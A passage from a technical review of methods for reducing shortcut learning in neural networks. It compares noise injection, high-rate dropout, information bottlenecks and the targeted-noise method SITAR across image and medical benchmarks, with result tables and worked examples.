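| Spain / Spain | 82.5% | 83.7% | 71.4% | 79.2% | 72.9% |
| Germany / US | 12.0% | 12.1% | 72.6% | 72.3% | about 70% |
| Germany / Spain | 26.8% | 18.8% | 69.4% | 68.8% | about 68% |
| Spain / US | 45.5% | 45.2% | 68.5% | 71.0% | about 74% |

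Trained on German COVID-19 images and US pneumonia images, the classifier missed 88% of COVID-19 cases from new hospitals, with or without noise. It recognised 99% of the pneumonia cases because it classified almost every image as pneumonia. It had probably learned to identify COVID-19 by the look of the German scans, which COVID-19 images from other hospitals don't share. Moving the decision threshold might help, since the classifier ranked patients better than chance, but choosing a new threshold would require labelled images from the new hospitals.

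For Spanish COVID-19 and US pneumonia images, Mai and Hall report that noise significantly reduced the gap in specificity between original and new sources, by 0.155. Specificity on new sources stayed at 45%, so the gap narrowed only because the share of COVID-19 cases recognised on the original sources fell from 65% to 49%. Results on new sources also varied more between seeds, with the standard deviation rising from 10 to 26 percentage points.

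Mai and Hall conclude that noise helps when the training sources are similar and may not be enough when they differ greatly. This is plausible because pixel noise can mask fine differences in texture between scanners but not large differences in contrast or positioning. But only one of their four pairs came from a single network, so the advantage could also come from some other feature of the two Spanish collections. A clearer test would use hospitals that each supplied images with both diagnoses, in different proportions, and reverse those proportions at test time.

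### Corrupted images are a different test

Many studies of noise injection measure *robustness to corruption*, meaning accuracy on images with added blur, snow, pixel noise or similar damage. A classifier can have this robustness and still rely on a shortcut. A blurred photograph of a cow in a field still shows plenty of green, so a network that identifies cows by the grass around them may still label it correctly.

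Pixel noise can even make a shortcut relatively more useful. Replacing a random 65% of the colour values in a 100-pixel digit with 0 or 1 lowers the average red value from 1 to about 0.68 if the digit is red, and raises it from 0 to about 0.33 if the digit is green. These averages have a standard deviation of only 0.05, so the colours remain easy to tell apart, while the thin strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8 become hard to see. This may explain why Li, Gai and Zhang found that Gaussian noise on the input made networks rely more on colour in their version of ColorMNIST.

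Ferianc and colleagues made the broadest comparison of noise types, adding noise to inputs, labels, activations, weights and gradients. They gave each method 50 tuning trials. Their out-of-distribution image tests mostly used 19 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. The best methods for image classification were random cropping and flipping, AugMix (which combines several simple edits of each image) and dropout. On CIFAR-10, cropping and flipping roughly halved the error on ordinary test images, as did AugMix, while dropout lowered it by a few percentage points.

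The methods that did best on ordinary images generally also did best on corrupted ones. Across four image datasets, the two rankings by error had an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the same order. This suggests that the noise mostly improved the classifiers in general, since a method that removed a useful shortcut would tend to do worse on ordinary images and better elsewhere. Ferianc and colleagues also trained classifiers on photographs and tested them on black-and-white sketches, where AugMix kept its high rank. Sketches lack colour and most texture, so this test comes closer to testing for shortcuts than blurring does, but it doesn't show which feature a network relied on.

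The benefits did not carry over well between kinds of data. Dropout, label smoothing and a method that perturbs inputs to diversify predictions worked best for text, while Gaussian noise on the weights, activations or inputs worked best for tabular regression. Within image classification, settings tuned on one dataset usually worked on another for AugMix, cropping and flipping, and dropout, but less reliably for Gaussian noise on the input. Settings transferred less well between network architectures, and in tabular regression they often increased the error on a new dataset. The noise strength that suits a vision network is therefore a poor guide for BERT, and each new application needs its own tuning.

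Samaddar and colleagues compared several bottlenecks under pixel noise, and on MNIST also under rotation. They scored the models by log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives the correct label a higher probability. Their own method, which chooses the number of active dimensions for each input, did best on noisy MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. On noisy ImageNet images, their version of Drop-Bottleneck did better than this method while letting through more than five times as much information, so stronger compression did not always go with greater robustness. The main comparisons include no network without a bottleneck, so they don't show whether compression itself helped.

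### Alternating clean and noisy training

If noise is always present during training, a network may never learn fine details. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) addresses this by adding one pass through noisy images after every five passes through clean ones. The noise is either Gaussian or *impulse noise*, which replaces random pixel values with black or white. The method also rescales the weight updates on noisy images to 40% of the size of the most recent clean updates, because noise can otherwise cause large, disruptive updates late in training.

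Gaussian noise adds only the second-order penalty already described for small noise, whereas impulse noise also changes the average image. If impulse noise replaces a share σ of the pixel values, an original value *x* between 0 and 1 becomes *x* + σ(½ − *x*) on average, which fades the image towards mid-grey. The network must therefore keep the loss low on images with reduced contrast. Wiemann and colleagues derive this from an approximation for small changes, so it is only a rough guide at their highest noise level, which replaces 65% of the pixel values.

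The next table gives error rates, so lower is better. WideResNet and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT is a vision transformer. "Renditions" are drawings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet classes. The last column uses whichever noise worked better in that row.

| Network and test images | Plain | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | AugMix | AugMix + noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
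| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 25.7% | 24.9% | 24.8% | 25.2% | 24.3% |
| WideResNet, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 52.6% | 47.5% | 49.3% | 36.9% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 25.8% | 25.5% | 25.1% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-50, corrupted ImageNet | 89.1% | 88.2% | 87.3% | 83.2% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-50, renditions | 63.2% | 62.4% | 61.8% | 55.3% | 54.6% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 20.1% | 19.5% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 17.5% |
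| ViT, corrupted ImageNet | 69.5% | 66.1% | 67.7% | 62.4% | 60.8% |
| ViT, renditions | 55.9% | 53.8% | 54.7% | 48.6% | 48.3% |

Alternating noise lowered the error in every row, including on clean images, and needed almost no extra computation. On corrupted CIFAR-100, most of the gain remained when Wiemann and colleagues left out the corruptions that consist of noise, so the benefit wasn't limited to noisy images. AugMix alone lowered the error far more on corrupted images and renditions, and adding noise to it lowered the error by at most another 1.6 points. But when ResNet-50 training already used Cutout, which masks patches of each image, adding Gaussian noise raised the error on renditions from 61.6% to 62.5%.

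Without the rescaling of updates, Gaussian noise lowered the error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images further, to 43.1%, but raised the error on clean images to 27.6%, worse than plain training. More frequent noisy passes had a similar effect. The reported settings therefore give up some robustness for better accuracy on clean images.

Wiemann and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise also makes vision transformers less likely to pick up spurious features. Their evidence is a few maps of where a network's attention falls. On a snowy photograph of a telephone pole, for example, attention moved from the snow to the pole after training with noise. However, the snow was added to the test image as a corruption and had not predicted the label in training. None of their test sets reverses a known shortcut, so the results concern corruption and changes of style.

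### Control tasks

Bottlenecks and dropout have also been compared in agents that learn by trial and error. Igl and colleagues combined a VIB with *selective noise injection*, in which the agent acts without noise and only part of each training update uses it. In a game where every episode had a new layout of rooms, this agent solved 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room ones, while the other agents solved under 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones. In CoinRun, the video game in which dropout hurt performance, adding the bottleneck with selective noise to weight decay and data augmentation improved performance on new levels. Without those two techniques, the bottleneck sped up learning but didn't prevent overfitting. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to balance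 poles of nearly equal length and tested it on much shorter and longer ones. Gradually raising β let the agent handle more new conditions, but past a certain point performance dropped sharply. Kim and colleagues placed a screen showing random pictures or noise in a corner of an agent's view as it explored mazes. In the hardest mazes, Drop-Bottleneck raised the average reward from 10–15 to 27–29 with the screen, and from 33 to 43 without it. The screen, like the digit in Occluded CIFAR, was irrelevant to the task. Changing a maze or a pole tests whether an agent can cope with new conditions, not whether it can give up a cue that earned it rewards in training.

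## Fine-tuning with very high dropout

Zhang and Bottou recommend fine-tuning a pretrained network with about 90% of its final representation randomly masked, so that it keeps using as many features as possible, including redundant ones. This is the opposite of a bottleneck, which is supposed to help by discarding features that the classifier can do without.

### Redundant features as insurance

Suppose a network could recognise cows by their shape, their coat or the grass around them, and any one of these features is enough on the training photographs. Once the network has learned one, using the other two doesn't improve its training accuracy, so training tends to leave them out. Learning these redundant features would still be useful, because the network could rely on them if the data changed and the first feature failed.

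Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning discards useful features. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) measured how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict. Models pretrained on large datasets had such an excess partway through fine-tuning but lost it by the end. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) discusses a similar case in CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 81.3% but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 58.1% to 53.8%. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning gave 81.7% on ImageNet and 63.0% on the shifted sets, better than either network alone.

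Lin and colleagues explain how combining two flawed models can produce the right answer. Suppose cows stood on grass and camels had brown fur in the training data, and the test image shows a brown dog on grass. A model that uses shape and background scores the image 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel. A model that uses shape and fur scores it 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both models are wrong, but their average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combined model correctly picks dog. It still uses both shortcuts, but each shortcut raises the score of a different wrong answer, while shape, the core feature, raises the score for dog in both models.

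This is one reason why *ensembles*, which combine several separately trained models, often do well on shifted data. Yunis (2026) found in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that the combined representations of several image networks supported much better OOD classification than those of one larger network. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) cites similar results for decision trees. However, ensembles take a lot of compute because every member has to be trained.

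### Masking nine tenths of the representation

Zhang and Bottou try to get the same benefit from a single network. They apply dropout only to the last representation layer, just before the classifier. In ResNet-50 this layer has 2,048 units, so at a dropout rate of 90% the classifier receives a new random selection of about 205 units each time.

At a dropout rate of 90%, a classifier can use a feature encoded by only one unit in 10% of training passes. If *k* units each provide enough information for the right answer, at least one survives with probability 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 65% for 10 units and 99% for 44. At a dropout rate of 50%, seven units are enough to reach 99%. A very high rate therefore makes the classifier rely on many more units. These units may encode different features or copies of the same one, and only different features protect the classifier when one of them stops predicting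 the label.

The experiments used four datasets, each with four *domains*, or kinds of image:

- VLCS has five classes of object from four photo collections;
- Office Home has 65 classes of everyday object in art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs;
- PACS has seven classes in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches;
- Terra Incognita has ten classes from wildlife cameras at four locations.

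Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned on three domains and tested on the fourth, then averaged the results over the four choices of test domain. They used held-out images from the training domains to choose the learning rate, weight decay and stopping point. The table gives OOD accuracy for ResNet-50 at different dropout rates.

| Dropout rate | VLCS | Office Home | PACS | Terra Incognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
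| None | 78.3% | 71.4% | 87.3% | 51.0% | 72.0% |
| 50% | 79.7% | 73.1% | 88.0% | 52.4% | 73.3% |
| 90% | 80.1% | 73.6% | 88.5% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| 95% | 80.4% | 73.0% | 88.4% | 52.3% | 73.5% |

The best ensemble or weight average of networks fine-tuned without dropout reached 72.9%, 1.1 points below a single network with 90% dropout. Ensembling high-dropout networks raised the average only to 74.6%. With ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer, high dropout raised accuracy from 70.5% to 71.4%. On Office Home and PACS, even the worst high-dropout run beat the best run of any other method, so the ResNet-50 result did not depend on a lucky choice of settings.

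A conventional dropout rate of 50% already gives 1.3 of the 2.0 points that ResNet-50 gains, so most of the benefit doesn't require extreme masking, and it may not require masking at all. Zhang and Bottou compare very high dropout to a form of L2 regularisation, or weight decay, but for plain fine-tuning they tried only weak weight decay, from 0.00001 to 0.0001. A much stronger penalty on the classifier's weights would be a useful control.

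These datasets also test a particular kind of shift, in which some features disappear or stop being informative. Sketches lack the colours and textures of photographs, and a new camera location has a new background. The datasets were not built to make these features indicate the wrong class, as colour does in ColorMNIST. Zhang and Bottou's toy example likewise sets features to zero at test instead of reversing them. The experiments therefore support the insurance argument for missing features, but not for reversed ones.

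### The features must already be there

High dropout works only if pretraining has produced useful features. When Zhang and Bottou trained ResNet-50 on VLCS from random weights, the best dropout rate was about zero, and rates above 50% lowered accuracy on both the training domains and the new one. They argue that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing features, which a network can do under heavy masking, but that learning new features that way is much harder. Other experiments on training from scratch also favour low rates. Liu and colleagues found that 15% was best for a mid-sized vision transformer on ImageNet. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) pretrained BERT and two Pythia language models with and without dropout. Rates of 10% to 30% made the models worse at predicting text and at downstream tasks, though the difference on MultiNLI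 was small.

The quality of pretraining also matters. Zhang and Bottou compared two ResNet-50 models pretrained on ImageNet, one using simply processed images and the other using images altered in many ways, which should produce a wider range of features.

| Pretraining | Plain fine-tuning | 90% dropout | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple image processing | 70.0% | 70.6% | 0.6 points |
| Many kinds of alteration | 72.0% | 74.0% | 2.0 points |

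Better pretraining alone added 2.0 points, more than dropout added on the simpler network. This fits the insurance argument, since dropout can only preserve what the network has. But two networks are too few to establish that dropout helps more when the representation is richer.

It can be hard to tell in advance whether a pretrained network has the right features. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one to compute angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested it on angles spanning both regions. The models had similar losses after pretraining, and their median accuracy on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning was 89%, but their accuracy on the mixed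 questions ranged from 7% to 50%.

The difference came from the internal representation. Yang and Park raised the accuracy of two poor models on mixed questions to 27% and 28% by training them to match the representation of one of the best models. Training them to match its outputs did not help. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, copying a better representation raised accuracy on unfamiliar two-step questions from 25.6% to 40.3%. None of these experiments used high dropout, but they suggest that its benefit could vary between networks that score equally well on ordinary tests. They also qualify the claim that fine-tuning only reweights features, because models with poor representations fitted the new task by reshaping those representations.

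### When to keep redundancy and when to remove it

Dropout's penalty is lower when a repeated signal is spread across units, while VIB's is lower when the signal is merged into one dimension. On a linear classifier, dropout's penalty falls by half when two units share a contribution equally. For VIB, suppose two dimensions carry the same signal, each with a mean-to-noise ratio of 2. The smallest possible KL term is 0.80 nats per dimension, or 1.61 in total. One dimension with a ratio of 2.83 would be just as informative, with a KL term of only 1.10 nats.

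Whether spreading weight across features helps depends on the features and on the shift. Suppose there are four features, each +1 or −1, and each predicts a two-valued label perfectly in training. A linear classifier trained with dropout gives them equal weight. An ideal bottleneck may keep any one of them, because each contains all the information about the label. The table gives test accuracy when core features still predict the label and shortcuts fail in one of three ways. The bottleneck's accuracy is averaged over the four features it might keep, and ties count as half right.

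| Features | What happens to the shortcuts | Dropout: all four features | Bottleneck: one random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 core, 3 shortcuts | They go missing | 100% | 62.5% |
| 1 core, 3 shortcuts | Each becomes random | 69% | 62.5% |
| 1 core, 3 shortcuts | All reverse | 0% | 25% |
| 3 core, 1 shortcut | It goes missing | 100% | 87.5% |
| 3 core, 1 shortcut | It becomes random | 100% | 87.5% |
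| 3 core, 1 shortcut | It reverses | 100% | 75% |

Dropout performs better than the bottleneck whenever most of the features are core features. If most are shortcuts, dropout still performs better when the shortcuts go missing, slightly better when they fail independently, and worse when they all reverse. The bottleneck's figures probably overstate its performance, because a real network is more likely to keep the feature it learns most easily, which is often a shortcut.

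The bottleneck has a clear advantage when only the core feature is always right. Suppose each of the three shortcuts is right 90% of the time in training, with independent errors. An ideal bottleneck keeps only the core feature, so it is right however the shortcuts change. The best linear classifier without noise also ignores the shortcuts. With 90% dropout, however, the least-squares weights are 0.084 for the core feature and 0.065 for each shortcut, so the three shortcuts together outweigh the core feature. This rarely causes errors in training, where all three are wrong on one example in a thousand. If they reverse and are right only 10% of the time, all three are wrong on 73% of examples, and accuracy falls to 27%. High dropout thus creates a reliance on shortcuts that noise-free training would eventually remove, and this reliance would be hard to detect because validation accuracy would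 be 99.9%.

On ColorMNIST neither method should help, because a classifier trained with either one still follows colour.

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of many shortcuts by adding 32 coloured patches to MNIST digits. In training, every patch had the colour assigned to the digit's class. At test time, each patch independently received a random colour with probability *p*. They compared single networks with an ensemble of two.

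| Probability *p* | First network | Second network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| 0.8 | 48.6% | 49.3% | 55.3% |
| 0.9 | 26.0% | 26.6% | 29.3% |

The ensemble was always better because the two networks had learned different subsets of the patches, which made the failure of a patch less damaging. With only one patch, both learned the same shortcut and combining them helped little. But networks can classify ordinary MNIST digits with about 99% accuracy, so the low scores suggest that even the ensemble relied mainly on the patches rather than the digit.

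### Tests since 2025

The most direct attempt to repeat the high-dropout result failed. *High-Rate Mixout* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with ResNet-50 on the same four datasets and a larger one, DomainNet. Average accuracy was 67.4% with high dropout and 67.8% with plain fine-tuning. On the four shared datasets, high dropout averaged 72.3% and plain fine-tuning 72.6%, compared with 74.0% and 72.0% in the original experiments.

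Aminbeidokhti and colleagues point out that they used a different optimiser, Adam, and half as many training steps. Their settings for plain fine-tuning also included up to 50% dropout on the classifier, so the baseline may already have had part of the benefit. The failure shows that the 2-point gain depends on details of the training procedure, but it doesn't refute the insurance argument.

Results from their own method support the broader idea of preserving pretrained features. The method, a version of mixout, temporarily restores 80% of ResNet-50's convolutional filters to their pretrained values at each training step. It reached 69.1% accuracy, slightly above the 68.8% of an ensemble of 18 networks. Most of its advantage over plain fine-tuning came from Terra Incognita, where accuracy rose by 5.8 points.

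They also found that ordinary dropout throughout a pretrained network can seriously reduce its accuracy. On Office Home, a rate of only 10% lowered ResNet-50's OOD accuracy by 5.4 points. The location of the masking evidently matters as much as the rate. VIBERT's dropout baseline performed poorly, but it masked every layer of BERT, so it is weak evidence against masking only the last one.

In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) tested a different kind of dropout on a known shortcut. They shared some units across all training examples and assigned each example a fixed random subset of the rest. These example-specific units were meant to absorb memorised details, and they switched them off at test time. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was about 45% with them on and 80% with them off. This gain is much larger than in the domain experiments, but it comes from removing memorised exceptions,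 so it doesn't show that keeping redundant features protects against a shortcut.

For language models the evidence is indirect. *FedLoDrop* (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large by training small added weight matrices, and applied dropout to those matrices rather than to the final representation. Average scores on ordinary language tasks rose at low dropout rates and began to fall at 30%. Yunis found that forcing the members of a language model ensemble to differ gave no better OOD predictions than training them independently, so encouraging more diversity may not help.

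The method may also need changes for language models that have no separate classifier. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) notes that some studies reporting strong OOD results fine-tuned models to complete a text pattern instead of training a new classifier. In that setup, masking 90% of the last layer would disturb a pretrained output layer that has always received the full representation.

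The two methods could be compared directly by fine-tuning BERT on SNLI with either 90% dropout or a VIB on its final sentence representation, and testing both models on the hard subset. The cues in those pairs tend to all favour the wrong label, so keeping redundant cues should help least there. If the artefacts are redundant once a model understands both sentences, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues argue, VIB should do better on the hard subset. Dropout might still do better on datasets where the cues are absent.

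## Aiming noise at suspected shortcuts

High dropout and a VIB treat a shortcut like any other feature that predicts the training labels. SITAR, a method by Pal and colleagues, first tries to find the shortcut and then adds noise mainly there. Nobody has to annotate the shortcut, because SITAR assumes that the features most strongly correlated with the label are the likely shortcuts.

### How SITAR works

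SITAR trains a classifier together with a *β-VAE*, a variational autoencoder whose KL term has weight β. The β-VAE turns each image into a short list of noisy numbers, *z*, and reconstructs the image from them. A high β encourages a *disentangled* representation, in which independent properties, such as colour and stroke thickness, are in separate dimensions of *z*.

Each training step has four parts:

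1. The encoder computes a mean μ and standard deviation σ for every dimension and draws *z* = μ + σε, as in a VIB.
2. For each dimension *i*, SITAR computes *vᵢ*, the absolute correlation between the means and the labels across the batch.
3. It adds further noise in proportion, *z̄ᵢ* = *zᵢ* + α*vᵢeᵢ*, where *eᵢ* is a standard normal draw and α sets the overall strength.
4. The classifier *f* computes scores from both *z* and *z̄*. Its loss is the cross-entropy on *f*(*z̄*) plus a *consistency term*, λ‖*f*(*z*) − *f*(*z̄*)‖², which penalises any change in the scores caused by the noise.

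At test time the classifier receives the means, without noise. The shortcut is still in the representation, but the classifier should have learned not to respond to it.

Pal and colleagues apply the usual expansion for small noise and find that the classifier's loss is approximately the ordinary cross-entropy plus

α² Σ *vᵢ*² (½ *Jᵢ*ᵀ*HJᵢ* + λ‖*Jᵢ*‖²).

Here *Jᵢ* is the derivative of the scores with respect to dimension *i*, and *H* is the second derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores. The penalty on a dimension therefore grows with the square of its correlation. A dimension with a correlation of 0.72 has a weight of 0.52, and one with a correlation of 0.1 has a weight of 0.01, so if the classifier is equally sensitive to both, the penalty on the first is 52 times as large.

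The part of the penalty that contains *H* shrinks as the classifier becomes confident, but the consistency term doesn't. This may explain why SITAR behaved like plain training on ColorMNIST when λ was zero, even with the noise on.

Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, the encoder could still make the noise relatively small by enlarging its means, as it can with fixed noise. The VAE's KL term penalises larger means. At the β of 2 that Pal and colleagues used, going from means of ±1 to ±2 in the colour dimension adds 3 nats per image to the loss.

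### Uniform and targeted noise on ColorMNIST

Pal and colleagues trained a β-VAE on ColorMNIST without labels and then computed the correlations. One of the model's ten latent dimensions stood out, with a correlation of about 0.72. Changing this dimension altered the colour of the reconstructed digit but largely preserved its shape, while changing dimensions with low correlations altered the shape.

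No shape dimension had a high correlation with the label, even though the digit's shape predicts it, because the label groups the digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9 and no simple property such as slant or roundness separates those groups. A classifier has to combine several dimensions. In the XOR problem studied by LaBonte and Muthukumar, the two core coordinates together determine the label, but neither correlates with it. On this problem, SITAR would add noise only to the shortcut. Its score measures how well one dimension predicts the label by itself, so it tests whether a feature is simple as much as whether it is predictive.

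With SITAR, test accuracy was close to the 75% that shape alone allows. JTT ("Just Train Twice") trains a network, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first network misclassified. Chroma-VAE reserves part of a VAE's representation for the shortcut and classifies images from the rest.

| Colour matches label on | Plain training | JTT | Chroma-VAE | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of images | 89.7% | 63.2% | 72.5% | 71.8% |
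| 10% of images | 10.3% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 72.5% |

The two scores for SITAR add up to 144%, so the noise didn't just turn wrong answers into guesses. Chroma-VAE did equally well here, but Pal and colleagues report that its robustness largely disappeared when they replaced its nearest-neighbour classifier with logistic regression or a small network. Chroma-VAE had only shrunk the shortcut in the remaining dimensions, and those classifiers could enlarge it again.

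The most useful control gives every dimension the same noise by setting each *vᵢ* to 1. With uniform noise, OOD accuracy stayed near the 10% reached by plain training. Targeted noise raised it to about 70%, and accuracy stayed between 65% and 70% over a range of noise strengths. Both versions use the same network, VAE and consistency term, so the difference comes from how the noise is distributed across dimensions. This comparison is cleaner than any of those for VIB.

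A linear classifier with squared loss shows why uniform noise fails. Its two inputs are single numbers for colour and digit class, which have correlations of 0.8 and 0.5 with the label, and the noise settings are the paper's ColorMNIST values of α = 1 and λ = 10. Uniform noise leaves colour with 1.7 times the weight of the digit, so the classifier still follows colour when the two conflict. Targeted noise gives the digit 1.3 times the weight of colour, and test accuracy rises from 10% to 75%.

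This only works if colour and shape occupy separate dimensions. Suppose the encoder outputs their sum and their difference. The sum correlates with the label at 0.78 and the difference at only 0.27, so SITAR adds much more noise to the sum. The best linear classifier then relies heavily on the difference, in which colour counts positively and shape negatively. Its total weight is 0.19 on colour and −0.02 on shape, so it follows colour completely. In the experiments, OOD accuracy was likewise about 10% when β was too low to separate the features, and approached 75% once β was above 1.

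Pal and colleagues also varied how often colour agreed with the label. When the two agreed on every training image, SITAR scored 70.3% on OOD data and plain training scored zero. When colour was random, so that there was no shortcut to remove, SITAR lowered in-distribution accuracy from 74.4% to 68.8%. This cost is what the penalty predicts, because the dimensions most correlated with the label are then those that encode shape. (Plain training at 90% agreement scored 27.3% in this experiment and 10.3% in the one above, so small differences between the two mean little.)

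### Photographs without counterexamples

Standard versions of CelebA and Waterbirds contain a few training images that contradict the shortcut. Pal and colleagues removed all of them from the training and validation data, so in their CelebA training set every blond person is a woman and everyone else is a man. They also made a second CelebA task, where the label is whether annotators found a face attractive, and all the attractive faces in training are unsmiling. The test sets contain every combination. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs for plain training and SITAR.

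| Task | Shortcut | Plain training | JTT | Chroma-VAE | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair | Gender | 27.5% ± 4.3 | 26.3% | 54.4% | 58.9% ± 2.5 |
| CelebA, attractive | Smiling | 15.3% ± 1.3 | 20.9% | 53.1% | 61.0% ± 1.7 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 23.9% ± 2.1 | 18.8% | 11.2% | 31.0% ± 1.8 |

JTT has little to work with here, because no training example contradicts the shortcut and so none deserves extra weight.

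Random guessing would score 50% in every group. SITAR exceeded this in all four groups on both CelebA tasks, which it could do only by using hair colour in the first task and something other than the smile in the second. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy of 31% is still well below chance, so the classifier mostly followed the background in that group. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 57.1%, close to the 56.8% of plain training. Always answering "landbird" would have scored 77.8%, since 4,510 of the 5,794 test images show landbirds.

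The noise settings may be part of the reason. The consistency penalty is proportional to α²λ, which was 10 on ColorMNIST, 0.1 on CelebA and 0.001 on Waterbirds. Pal and colleagues chose settings by class-balanced accuracy on validation data without counterexamples. A classifier that relies on the background can score 100% on such data, so this rule can't favour a setting strong enough to remove the shortcut.

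All of these networks were trained from scratch on images of 64 × 64 pixels. In further experiments, Pal and colleagues put the β-VAE on top of a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned everything together. The VAE then reconstructs the ResNet's 2,048 features instead of pixels, using 512 dimensions, which avoids the difficult task of reconstructing detailed photographs. But they used the standard datasets, which contain counterexamples, and chose among models by worst-group accuracy on validation data. This requires shortcut labels in the validation set, so these experiments can't show that SITAR works without such labels. They also took the scores of competing methods from earlier papers instead of rerunning them. One competitor, the diffusion-based classifier by Li and colleagues, had no pretraining, so its score isn't comparable with a pretrained ResNet's.

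The task in the remaining benchmark, Camelyon17, is to decide whether a microscope image of tissue contains a tumour. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and the test images come from hospitals that supplied no training images. SITAR scored 83.3% on them and plain training 81.6%, with standard deviations of 2.1 and 0.6 points between runs. If each average covers three runs, as on the other benchmarks, the difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it could easily be chance. In-distribution accuracy was nearly the same, at 95.4% and 95.6%.

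Li and colleagues report a much larger gain on Camelyon17, from 78.3% with plain training to 90.8%. Their diffusion model learns what images of each class look like, then picks the class under which a new image is most probable. It can't reach a low training loss by modelling the shortcut alone, because it has to account for the whole image. The two papers used different image sizes and networks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that targeted noise is not the most promising remedy for differences between hospitals.

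### When the core feature has the highest correlation

SITAR depends on the shortcut having a higher correlation with the label than any dimension that encodes the core feature. This condition can fail. Suppose the task is to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, and colour always distinguishes them. In 90% of the training photographs, ripe tomatoes lie in a crate and unripe ones hang on the plant. Colour then has a correlation of 1 with the label, and the background has a correlation of 0.8. The table compares ColorMNIST with the tomato example, using the same linear classifier and noise settings as before.

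| Data | Noise | Weight on core feature ÷ weight on shortcut | Accuracy in training | Accuracy when the shortcut reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | None | 0.30 | 90% | 10% |
| ColorMNIST | Uniform | 0.60 | 90% | 10% |
| ColorMNIST | Targeted | 1.32 | 75% | 75% |
| Tomatoes | None | No weight on shortcut | 100% | 100% |
| Tomatoes | Uniform | 1.29 | 100% | 100% |
| Tomatoes | Targeted | 0.84 | 90% | 10% |

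Plain training solves the tomato task perfectly. Targeted noise suppresses the tomato's colour more than the background, so the classifier relies on the background instead. When the penalty is strong, the weight on each feature is roughly proportional to 1/*v*, so the less predictive feature gets more weight whether or not it is the core feature.

A drop in validation accuracy gives some warning here, but it isn't enough to show that the method has failed. Accuracy falls from 100% to 90% in this case, but it also falls from 90% to 75% on ColorMNIST, where the method is working as intended.

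An earlier study provides some evidence on how often real data resemble the tomatoes. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) also trained β-VAEs and looked for dimensions that predict the label, but then had a person inspect the candidates. They ranked the dimensions by how far apart the classes lie along each one and, separately, by the size of each one's weights in a linear classifier. The table shows where the known or suspected shortcut ranked. The lemon network had 10 dimensions and the others had 32.

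| Dataset | Shortcut | Rank by class separation | Rank by classifier weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | Colour | 1 | 1 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Patient's position | 1 | 2 |
| Lemon quality | Zoom level | 1 | 2 |
| Fake speech detection | Silence at the start | 2 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 2 | 3 |
| CelebA | Gender | 3 | 3 |

The shortcut was always near the top, which supports using predictiveness to draw up a shortlist, but the top-ranked dimension wasn't reliably the known shortcut. The shortcut ranked first on both measures only on ColorMNIST, the dataset on which Pal and colleagues based most of their analysis. On Waterbirds and CelebA, one or two other dimensions were more predictive, and a method like SITAR would have given those more noise than the shortcut. These results don't prove that SITAR targets the wrong dimension on those two datasets, because neither measure is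 quite the same as correlation and the extra dimensions might encode other shortcuts rather than core features.

Müller and colleagues also found that one latent dimension can mix a shortcut with a valid feature. In the COVID-19 data, patients with the disease appeared closer to the scanner, and changing the dimension for position also changed the appearance of the lungs. Noise in that dimension would hide both. A β-VAE separates features well only if they vary independently, but a shortcut by definition varies with the label.

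Networks also sometimes over-rely on the less predictive feature, as they did with the amplified shortcut in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues. In a perfectly disentangled version of those data, SITAR would put more noise on the core feature than on the shortcut.

### Penalties that shrink both features

SITAR is one member of a larger family. For a linear classifier, its penalty is weight decay with a separate strength for each feature, equal to the squared correlation times a constant. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, examined several penalties of this general type. They assume that experts have already named some of the core features ("known concepts"), while the rest ("unknown concepts") are mixed up with shortcuts. The penalties they compare are

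- **L2**, ordinary weight decay on the unknown concepts and shortcuts;
- **L1**, which penalises the absolute size of those weights and tends to set many of them to zero;
- **EYE**, which combines L1 and L2 to favour the known concepts;
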